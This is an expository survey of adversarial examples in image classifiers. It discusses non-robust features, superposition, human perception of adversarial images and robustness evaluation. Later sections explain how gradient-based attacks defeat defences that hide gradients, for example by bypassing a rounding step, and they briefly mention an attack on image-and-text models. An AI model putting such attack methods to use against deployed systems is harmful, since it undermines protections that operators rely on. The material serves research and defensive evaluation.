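The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked why scientists investigate whether emeralds are green but not whether they are "grue", which means green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald that anyone examines before t fits both descriptions. Mentioning a time doesn't disqualify "grue", because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before t, green after) would also have to mention t to define "green", as grue before t and bleen afterwards. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practices.

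Test accuracy has the same limitation. If all the test images date from before t, a classifier that detects green and one that detects grue get the same score. Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features rests on a similar pair, which differ only on perturbed images.

The philosopher W. V. Quine replied to Goodman that we prefer certain features because evolution shaped our senses to respond to those that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust them. Non-robust features lack this support, because researchers find them with perturbations that change a machine's answer but not a person's. But Quine also expected scientists in mature fields to gradually abandon our inborn sense of similarity in favour of whatever features gave the best-confirmed and most fruitful results.

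Buckner thinks neural networks might speed this up. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first contest. He speculates that such programs rely on patterns spread across the whole protein chain that no person can grasp. If so, a rule against using features that people can't understand would have prevented a real advance in biology.

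### Ensembles and containments

To decide which non-robust features to keep, Buckner recommends sorting them into types. He starts from two types that Goh had constructed for linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. If a is the list of weights and σ the standard deviation of the sum over the data, the average agreement between the feature and the label under an ℓ2 attack of size ε is

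$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]-\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma}$$

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is how much of that an attacker can remove. A pattern that varies little across the data has a small σ, so an attacker can easily reverse it.

Goh looked for useful, non-robust features in the task of telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Among the main directions in which those images vary, finer patterns were less useful and less robust, and none was clearly both useful and non-robust. However, he found two ways to combine these directions into useful, non-robust features.

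Suppose an ensemble adds up 100 independent features, each of which predicts the correct one of two classes 54% of the time. Their sum predicts it about 84% of the time. If an attacker can shift each feature by a fifth of its standard deviation, the sum's accuracy drops to about 16%. All 100 features contain real information about the class, but each contains so little that this small shift makes it wrong more often than right.

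A containment is a feature that combines a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the robust one has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label and the useless one has an average agreement of 0. Their sum, scaled to a variance of 1, has an average agreement of 0.57. An attacker who can shift the useless part by 3 lowers this to about −1.6. The containment counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though its usefulness comes entirely from the robust part.

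Buckner compares containments to grue and would treat them as unwanted artefacts, since the robust part of a containment predicts at least as well as the whole. He suggests that science might keep ensembles, but he describes them as robust, whereas the ensembles Goh constructs are useful and non-robust. The case for keeping ensembles is therefore weaker than Buckner thought, though they do contain real evidence.

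In their reply to Goh, Ilyas and colleagues argued that their fixed-target experiment rules out containments. An attack on a containment would reverse only the useless part, so a new network would learn to associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary images. The new network did not fail, so it must have learned something else, plausibly ensembles.

### A test with four kinds of learning

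Buckner also recommends triangulation, which sociologists use because they can't fully trust any single survey method. They study the same question with several methods and take an answer more seriously if several of them produce it. Researchers could likewise apply different learning methods to the same images and see which features recur.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary supervised learning with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to produce similar representations of two altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise.

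1. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, following Ilyas and colleagues.
2. They trained a network on each version with each of the four methods.
3. They added a simple linear classifier to the network's internal features, trained it on the labels of the same version, and tested it on ordinary images.
4. They divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with the original images.

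The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, although the non-robust features had worked well in supervised learning. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. If these patterns belonged to the photographs as an outline does, other learning methods should be able to use them too.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the non-robust images still show their original objects, and a network trained without labels gains little from learning a faint perturbation on top of them. A perturbation of length 0.5 in a CIFAR-10 image adds at most 0.00008 to the average squared error per pixel value, so a network trained to fill in missing patches can leave it out with almost no increase in error. The low ratio may show only that the patterns are faint.

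Another of their experiments largely avoids this problem. Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from networks trained without labels, by altering random noise until such a network responded to it as it would to a photograph. They then trained new networks on the results. Accuracy on ordinary images, in percent, was as follows (guessing gives 10%):

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
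|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive network | 18.7 | 60.0 | 10.1 | 13.7 |
| Masked-image network | 12.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Diffusion network | 14.1 | 14.1 | 18.1 | 31.1 |

Supervised learning uses any pattern that predicts the labels, however faint, yet it learned little from features that supported 60% accuracy in contrastive learning. This is better evidence that many non-robust features depend on how the network learned.

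Adversarial examples showed the same division, transferring well between supervised networks of three designs but poorly between networks of the same design trained in different ways. The division is not absolute, though. An attack on the full contrastive objective lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified version lowered it to 33.2%.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine detail misleads a network independently of the picture it comes from. They took photographs that an ordinary network misclassified but an adversarially trained one got right, and transplanted the fine detail onto photographs that both networks had labelled correctly. The wrong label carried over in only 0.17% of cases. When they reassembled the original pictures from their own parts, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time, so the cutting and joining had not destroyed the effect. The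 fine detail misled the network only in combination with the picture it came from. This does not fit the idea of a pattern that makes a network answer "gibbon" wherever it appears, although a weak pattern might also be outweighed by strong evidence in the photograph it was moved to.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

Neither Buckner's argument nor the test of four learning methods explains what happens inside a network when a perturbation succeeds. One proposed explanation starts from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which studied why a single unit in a network often responds to many unrelated concepts. A layer with n units can represent n features without overlap by giving each a direction perpendicular to all the others. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap slightly.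 This is called superposition, and the overlap causes interference between features.

Suppose a layer has two units and stores five features as arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The network reads how strongly a feature is present by measuring how far the layer's activity extends along its arrow:

$$\text{reading of feature } j = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Here a is the true strength of each feature and v is its arrow. The dot product of two neighbouring arrows is 0.31, so when only feature 2 is present, at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 0.31 even though feature 1 is absent. The network can learn to ignore readings below 0.5. But if an attacker activates both neighbours of feature 1, the reading rises to 0.62, and the network wrongly detects feature 1.

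With more features, the attacker can make much smaller changes to each one. If a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them cannot be below about 0.2. Suppose every overlap is 0.2 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker who changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, choosing the signs so that the effects add up, moves the target feature's reading by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1. Random changes of the same size would typically move it by 0.1. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, but the small contributions now come from overlapping features inside the network as well as from pixels.

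### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this with a network trained to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by varying how often each feature appeared in the data, since a network stores more features when each one is rare. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to a small attack rose with the number of features stored per dimension, but dipped where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one.

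Researchers cannot yet control or directly measure superposition in a realistic image classifier. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders as an indirect measure. These try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features chosen from a large set. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, which suggests that features overlapped less in these versions. But adversarial training might also have made the activity easier to rebuild by simplifying it in some other way.

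They also counted active features in the network's last stage. Clean images activated 126 on average, and images altered by an attack with many small steps activated 351. A one-step attack raised the count only to 128. If every successful attack worked by activating many overlapping features in that stage, the one-step attack should have raised the count more.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task for which they could calculate the most efficient attack. Each class has several inputs that count as evidence for it, and the correct label is the class with the largest total. This made it possible to check that an attack had not changed the correct answer. The network had to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. To push an example from class j to class k, the best perturbation is

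$$\delta\propto W^{\top}(w_k-w_j)$$

where W is the matrix that maps inputs into the narrow layer and each w is the direction in which the network reads one class. Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched this prediction. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the match was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested.

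The same study offers an explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. Networks trained from different random starting points each represented seven classes in a two-dimensional layer. When the inputs varied independently, the networks arranged the classes differently, and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When the inputs were linked in pairs, transfer rose to 33%. When all the inputs shared a common pattern of correlations, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and transfer reached 98%. Correlations in the data thus determined which features overlapped, and the overlap determined which attacks two networks shared.

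The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, with a narrow layer before the final classification. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The correlation in two dimensions is partly unavoidable, because there are few ways to move from one class to another. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 58.7%, compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

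The researchers then removed the narrow layer and increased weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. This reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Ordinary training choices can therefore create the conditions for interference. At the mildest setting, overlap between classes explained little about the attacks, though interference in earlier layers might explain more. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

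### Why robust networks store fewer features

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combined this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Elimadi used the same kind of network, with 100 features and 20 units, but fixed in advance which features were robust by multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. A small attack could then easily erase the 70 weak features.

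Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features out of 100 at all four levels of sparsity tested. An ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. Elimadi proposes that adversarial training removes non-robust features, so the network has fewer features to store and therefore less superposition. On this view, Ilyas and colleagues described what the network learns from the data, while the superposition account describes how the network stores it.

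The result is less surprising than the exact match suggests. The weak features never exceed 0.2, and the attack could change the input by a total length of roughly 1, enough to outweigh any of them. They also contribute very little to the reconstruction the network is trained to produce. The original definition required non-robust features to be both fragile and predictive of a label, but these are only fragile, because the task has no classes. The experiment shows that the two accounts can fit together, but not that they do in image classifiers.

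### What the accounts predict

Some adversarial examples, like those that Nakkiran constructed, seem to be bugs of a single network. The table includes them for comparison.

| Account | Attacks should transfer between | More images from the same source should | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real patterns | Models that learn the same patterns | Not help, since the patterns remain predictive | Predictive patterns in the data that people do not use |
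| Artefacts | Models that process images in similar ways | Not help unless the processing changes | The network's design and the way it learns |
| Interference | Models whose features overlap in similar ways | Not help while features outnumber dimensions | Limited room in the network, with correlations in the data |
| Bugs | Hardly any models | Help if the bugs come from fitting noise | The training of one particular network |

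The clearest evidence comes from how attacks transfer between networks. Li and colleagues found that attacks often transfer between network designs but seldom between learning methods, as one would expect if non-robust features were artefacts. The other two accounts can explain this finding with an extra assumption. If the features are real patterns, photographs may contain a great many faint regularities, and each learning method may pick up different ones. If the cause is interference, each method may arrange its features differently. Stevinson and colleagues showed that arrangement can control transfer, but their networks all learned from labels, so the result doesn't show that arrangement explains the difference between learning methods.

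Testing whether more data removes adversarial examples can distinguish bugs from the other accounts, but not those accounts from one another. A larger sample only measures a real pattern more precisely. An artefact like the Gibbs overshoot would also remain, since adding more waves does not remove the overshoot. Interference would remain too, because more images do not give a layer more dimensions. A wider network would have more room, though it might use the room to store more features. More data did eliminate the quadratic network's errors on the concentric spheres, but that task had no non-robust feature that predicted the answer, so the errors came only from imprecise weights.

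In an experiment by Crawford and colleagues, sharpness-aware minimisation protected against bugs, the errors peculiar to one network, without making the network's predictive features more robust. This training method looks for network weights that still work well after small changes. With attacks of 1/255 per pixel value, the share of successful attacks that were bugs fell from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average ℓ2 distance needed to manipulate the features that several networks shared stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

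Neither the data nor the network alone seems to explain which photographs an ordinary network gets wrong and a robust one gets right. Zhang and colleagues compared many pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In every pair, the robust network alone was right on about 3% to 5% of ImageNet images. When they compared these sets of images across different network designs, the images common to two sets usually made up less than 15% of all the images in the two sets.

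### Whether relying on invisible features counts against competence

If competence means using the features that define a class, whether a model that uses non-robust features is competent depends on who or what defines the class. People labelled the images in ImageNet by looking at them, so a pattern invisible to people can at best correlate with the label "panda". The shape of a protein or the presence of a tumour does not depend on what anyone sees, so such a pattern may indicate it more accurately than the signs that experts use. Buckner's defence of inscrutable features is strongest in these fields.

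Even in medicine, a real pattern may be unreliable in use. Mouton and colleagues found the same reversal on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans, as on the tissue images. An ordinary network was 82.9% accurate and an adversarially trained one 72.6%, but on degraded scans the ordinary network's accuracy was 27.7% and the other's was 60.9%. The researchers recommend choosing between such networks based on where the system will be used, and note that nobody has established which trade-off doctors would prefer.

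Buckner reaches a similar position from the philosophy of science. An explanation can have virtues other than making sense to people, such as precision, accuracy and independence from background conditions. Non-robust features can provide precision and accuracy, but the retinal scans show that they can depend heavily on background conditions. Forecasters can rely on the Doppler effect because they know what produces it and when it will mislead them, but users of the more accurate retinal network don't know this about the patterns behind its answers.

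## What human responses to adversarial images say about machine competence

A network that labels a panda "gibbon" may still have learned what pandas look like. Psychologists are cautious about inferring ignorance from mistakes, because people, infants and animals often know more than their behaviour shows. Several groups have shown adversarial images to people to find out how much human and machine errors differ.

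### Performance and competence

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most of us also lose track of a sentence with several clauses nested inside one another, because we run out of memory, not because we don't know the grammar. But someone who speaks only English fails to understand Mandarin because they don't know the language.

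Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish between performance and competence in machines, as developmental psychologists do in infants. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But in experiments, infants stared longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, as if surprised. They may drop toys only because they can't control their hands well.

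The same method can confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might be the reason. So researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

So a bizarre error doesn't necessarily mean that knowledge is missing. A program can also get a high score without the relevant knowledge, for example by identifying cows by the grass under them.

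The claim that a classifier uses the features that define a class is closest to Chomsky's sense of competence. The claims that it makes few errors on similar images and that it succeeds wherever a person does are both about performance.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Firestone describes three ways to keep superficial limits from distorting a comparison between people and machines:

1. Give the machine human limits. Our eyes blur everything outside the centre of our gaze, and a screen cannot show a change smaller than one brightness step, but a network receives the exact numbers. If a perturbation never reaches the brain, people's indifference to it shows nothing about how the brain recognises objects.
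2. Give people the machine's limits. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of 1,000 labels, even for a pattern that a person would simply describe as stripes.
3. Give each a task that suits it. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give water to rats and money to adults, because the same reward would not work for both.

An experiment on small patches of photographs shows why the third condition matters. Ullman and colleagues found that people's ability to recognise an object from a patch drops sharply once the patch shrinks below a critical size, whereas networks' accuracy declines gradually. They concluded that people and networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But they had chosen the patches to suit people, and when Funke and colleagues chose patches to suit networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

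Firestone's other example of this condition is less convincing. Many networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer revealed the class, and these networks classified the same kind of picture as a cat. Firestone concludes that networks could use shape all along but their training had not required it. The result shows only that networks can learn to use shape, which doesn't mean they could already use it before the new training.

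Some failures remain even under fair conditions. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same, and all nine performed at or near chance. People learn one version of the task from six examples, but the best network was still not significantly above chance on it after a million. Poor human eyesight cannot explain why people did better, and people and networks chose between the same two labels. Firestone concludes that these networks probably lacked the ability itself. Researchers would have to rule out superficial explanations in the same way for adversarial images.

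### Guessing the machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments in which 1,800 participants judged images under limits like the machine's. Many of the images were "fooling images", patterns that look meaningless but networks confidently label as familiar objects. The researchers who first made them had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

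In the first experiment, people saw 48 of these patterns, each with the network's label and a label from another pattern, and guessed which label the network had given. They were right 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels, and 88% of them still beat chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks' answers are less strange than they seem. People can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is a dog, but a classifier can only pick the label that fits best.

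This cannot be the whole explanation, because Goodfellow and colleagues tested a network that could reject every digit, and it still usually classified random noise as a digit.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to measuring agreement by counting how many people beat chance. With 48 labels, the method counted anyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 images as agreeing with it, along with half of those who matched it exactly once. Someone guessing at random has a 37% chance of matching the network exactly once and a 26% chance of matching it at least twice, so the method would count about 45% of random guessers as agreeing with it. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on even half of the images.

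Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed:

| Images in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, all labels | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
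| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with misleading textures | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five new experiments to find out what people had been relying on. One fooling image, which the network labels "volcano", contains a bright orange curve. The researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, since these can also contain such a curve. Across ten images with similarly plausible alternatives, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, where chance was 25%. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8% of the time. The network was more than 99% confident of its label with all 1,000 labels available. People had apparently been using colour and simple shapes to rule out implausible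 labels.

Agreement between people and networks also depended heavily on the choice of image. When people saw different patterns that the network had labelled just as confidently, agreement could fall below chance. For static-like images made to fool AlexNet or ResNet-18, agreement was no better than chance overall, and it was not significantly above chance for any single image. Using images that fooled many networks did not help. When the alternative labels were plausible, two networks agreed on such an image more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

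Firestone, who reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, replied that he and Zhou had only wanted to test whether the images were totally unrecognizable. If 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, he argued, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if nobody loses much. This defends the original claim well, but average agreement, which was low, is the better measure of whether people and networks classify images the same way.

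None of these experiments used changes as small as the one that made a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in that picture, even if they had to choose between labels. They argued that this inability might reflect the limits of our eyes more than how we recognise objects.

### Images that make models disagree

Researchers who alter a photograph to fool a model usually assume that its correct label stays the same, but this is doubtful when the change is large. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoided this assumption by making images on which two models disagree. If one model labels an image a 7 and not a 3, and the other does the reverse, at least one of them must be wrong about what people see.

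To make such an image, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of a score:

$$c=\min\{p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\}$$

Here p_A(7) is the probability model A assigns to a 7 being present, and the other terms work the same way. The score is high only if all four numbers are high. If A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "3", while B gives 0.8 to "3" and 0.1 to "7", the score is 0.8. The researchers required a score of at least 0.75.

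They did this for every pair among nine models of handwritten digits, and for models trained on CIFAR-10, then asked people how likely each class was to be present in each image. When both models were ordinary digit classifiers, the images mostly looked like nothing recognizable to people. This counted against both models, because each could have rejected all ten digits. One model's training had included pictures that were not digits, but it still classified these images as digits.

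A generative model best predicted people's judgements of digits. It learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for the image, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only to map images to labels. On CIFAR-10, the best predictor of people's judgements was a model that combined the two approaches. No model fully explained the human responses.

Golan and colleagues point out that accurate models mostly agree on ordinary test images, so these images give little evidence about which model works most like a person. The images they made did reveal differences in how closely the models work like people, and this is some of the best evidence that models with high scores can recognise things in quite different ways.

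### Photographs shown for a fifteenth of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether perturbations of photographs that fool networks also fool people. They attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, since a perturbation that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They also added a layer that blurred the image roughly as the eye does, to limit the networks to details people could see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, enough for people to notice.

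Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random patterns. They then chose between two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". At this speed people make mistakes even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect is easier to detect. The brain also has less time to use its feedback connections, which the networks lacked.

Any visible perturbation might make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers added two controls. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept its size and texture but destroyed its effect on networks. In the other, they used a picture of something that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane, and perturbed it towards "dog". People had to answer "cat" or "dog", and more than half the time they chose the class the attack had targeted. This happened with all three pairs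 of classes, so the perturbations did more than make the pictures harder to recognise.

People also made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on those with upside-down perturbations, although the evidence was weaker for the spider and snake pair than for the other two pairs. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same size and design in which the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points.

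The effect on networks was far larger. The ten networks used in the attack got every attacked picture wrong, partly because Elsayed and colleagues kept only the pictures that fooled all ten. They report that two other networks, which are a better comparison, got between 6% and 17% of the attacked pictures right, depending on the classes, and between 85% and 95% of the pictures with upside-down perturbations.

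### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues also tested smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps, without a time limit. They showed people two altered copies of the same picture and asked which looked more like a particular class. In one experiment, both copies might show an omelette, with one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some trials people chose the more cat-like copy and in others the more truck-like one. The picture's content could not explain their choices because it was the same in both copies.

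In the three main experiments, people chose the copy that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, on average. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation but was reliable even at two brightness steps. Changing the question about the same two pictures also changed people's choices, so they were responding to something related to the class and not simply picking the clearer or more distorted copy.

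This is strong evidence that people respond to some of the patterns that mislead networks. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. In another experiment, people found perturbations from a self-attention network (the type that includes vision transformers) more convincing than those from a convolutional network. The self-attention network's perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer the copy with stronger edges.

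At two brightness steps, however, people made the choice the attack favoured only 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. People also made relatively few errors when they had to name what was in a single picture, even at 16 steps. The perturbations affected people's judgements mainly when the content of the picture did not determine the answer.

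### Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks

Changing the network that made the perturbations produced a much larger effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions. People saw a picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine labels, such as "dog", "frog" or "crab".

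The largest perturbations in the main comparison had an ℓ2 length of 30, while two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart. Perturbations made with the ordinary network hardly affected people. When they were made with one of the adversarially trained networks, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong label, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a photograph from the target class, within the same size limit, didn't have this effect.

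Gaziv and colleagues conclude that human vision has weaknesses that earlier experiments missed. But their perturbations, with a length of 30, were much larger than the panda perturbation, which has a length of about 2.7. Spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, a length of 30 changes each value by about 20 brightness steps.

The new label may also sometimes have been correct. If a perturbation adds something that looks like a cat to a picture of a dog, a person who answers "cat" has not clearly made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues defined the correct label as the one a person would give with unlimited time, and their pictures generally kept their original label by this standard. But Gaziv and colleagues found that the effect hardly changed when people saw the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds. The effect was also at least as strong when they started from random noise, where people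 chose the target label 70% of the time. Noise contains no animal that people could misperceive, so the perturbation must have added something they recognised, even if it was often unconvincing.

The results are better evidence about the networks than about human weakness. Adversarial training produced a network whose perturbations changed pictures in ways that people found meaningful. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to affect people as much as they affected a second network trained the same way, a much smaller gap than with ordinary networks. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar difference in models of how brain regions respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Using human brain scans and image changes too small to notice, it found brain-like patterns of sensitivity only in the adversarially trained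 models.

### Whether human errors excuse machine errors

Adversarial images fool people less than they fool networks, so they can still be evidence about a network's competence. When Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures for a fifteenth of a second, people made a few more mistakes, while networks got most of the pictures wrong. With unlimited time, people rarely mistake what the picture shows, and perturbations of a few brightness steps only slightly influence which of two nearly identical copies they choose.

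Newer attacks can still mislead models with changes that people often miss. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) describes an attack on models that process both images and text. People who knew to look for perturbations identified only 42% of the attacked images when the perturbations were 16 brightness steps and 27.4% when they were 8. These figures measure whether people noticed the changes, not whether the changes misled them.

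The comparison is unfair to networks because an attacker can compute the gradient through a network and follow it towards an error, but nobody can do this with a brain. Every attack on people in these experiments instead used images designed to fool networks. Elsayed and colleagues therefore offer two explanations for why people resist these images when they have enough time. The brain's feedback connections may make people more robust, or people may have many adversarial examples that cannot be found using networks without such connections.

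One way to narrow this gap is to train a network on people's answers and design adversarial images against the network instead. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human* (2025) used images close to the boundary between two of a network's classes. People disagreed about many of these images and took longer to answer when they disagreed most. Training on the group's answers made a model about 4% more accurate at predicting them, and training on one person's answers added about 2%. The researchers then made images intended to shift particular people's answers. The modest gains suggest that using such a model is still a poor substitute for computing gradients through the brain itself.

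A fairer comparison uses networks that the attacker also cannot see inside. The figures of 85.3% for a network and 52% for people come from such a comparison, so access to the gradient does not explain all of the difference. Some of it may exist because the network is much more like the networks used in the attack than a brain is. Li and colleagues found that perturbations transfer poorly even between networks that learned in different ways. We therefore don't know how people would fare against an attack designed for the human brain.

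People may have undiscovered weaknesses on other images, but that does not matter if competence means succeeding wherever a capable person succeeds. The network fails by this standard because it misclassifies the adversarial image of a panda, which people recognise when they have enough time.

If competence means using the features that define a class, human errors weaken the case against networks. People who saw a perturbed image of a cat for 63 milliseconds sometimes answered "dog", although they know what cats are. Such an error therefore doesn't prove that a concept is missing, although the Potemkin village argument assumed it did.

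A limit on performance can explain human errors on adversarial images, because the errors mostly disappear when people have more time. Nobody has found a similar limit that explains an ordinary network's errors. The network already receives every pixel exactly, and Elsayed and colleagues still found perturbations that fooled it when they blurred its input to imitate the eye. Adversarial training helps, but it changes what the network has learned, so its success does not show that the ordinary network already had the right knowledge.

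## How robustness is measured and what it costs in accuracy

Researchers use robust accuracy to measure failures that test accuracy misses, but it is also a single percentage, and people can read too much into it.

Measuring robust accuracy exactly would require checking, for every image, whether any allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020) that this problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, and exact methods do not work on large ones. Researchers therefore attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. A better attack might fool it on more images, so the result is only an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can put that limit far too high.

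### Defences that only hid the gradient

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a network can look robust merely because its gradient is useless to the attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The designers of all nine had argued that their defences could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the network, but seven relied on hidden or misleading gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets that the designers had chosen. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for four of the seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the others.

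A defence may, for example, round each pixel value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. Because the rounded image is almost the same as the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the whole system, then computed the gradient as if the rounding step had done nothing. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps can still lead the classifier to make an error. When a defence altered the image at random before classifying it, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

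They also listed five signs of a hidden gradient. For instance, an attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, and an attack with many small steps should beat a single-step one. If either doesn't happen, the attack is probably at fault. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned that some defences hide their gradients without showing the signs.

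### AutoAttack and RobustBench

These failures happened because the people who designed a defence usually also chose and tuned the attack that tested it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed test that needs no tuning. It combines four attacks. Two follow the gradient and adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and one tries random changes without using the gradient. An image counts as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds.

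The two gradient attacks use different losses. The first uses the usual loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the correct label approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 would leave every answer unchanged, but the probabilities would be so close to 1 that a computer would round the gradient to zero. The second attack avoids this problem by using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 89.5% of the images correctly under the first attack and none under the second. Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%.

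Croce and Hein tested 49 published models that contained no random element. For all but one of them, a version of AutoAttack that uses slightly more computation gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported. The standard version gave a figure more than 10 percentage points below the reported one for 13 of the models.

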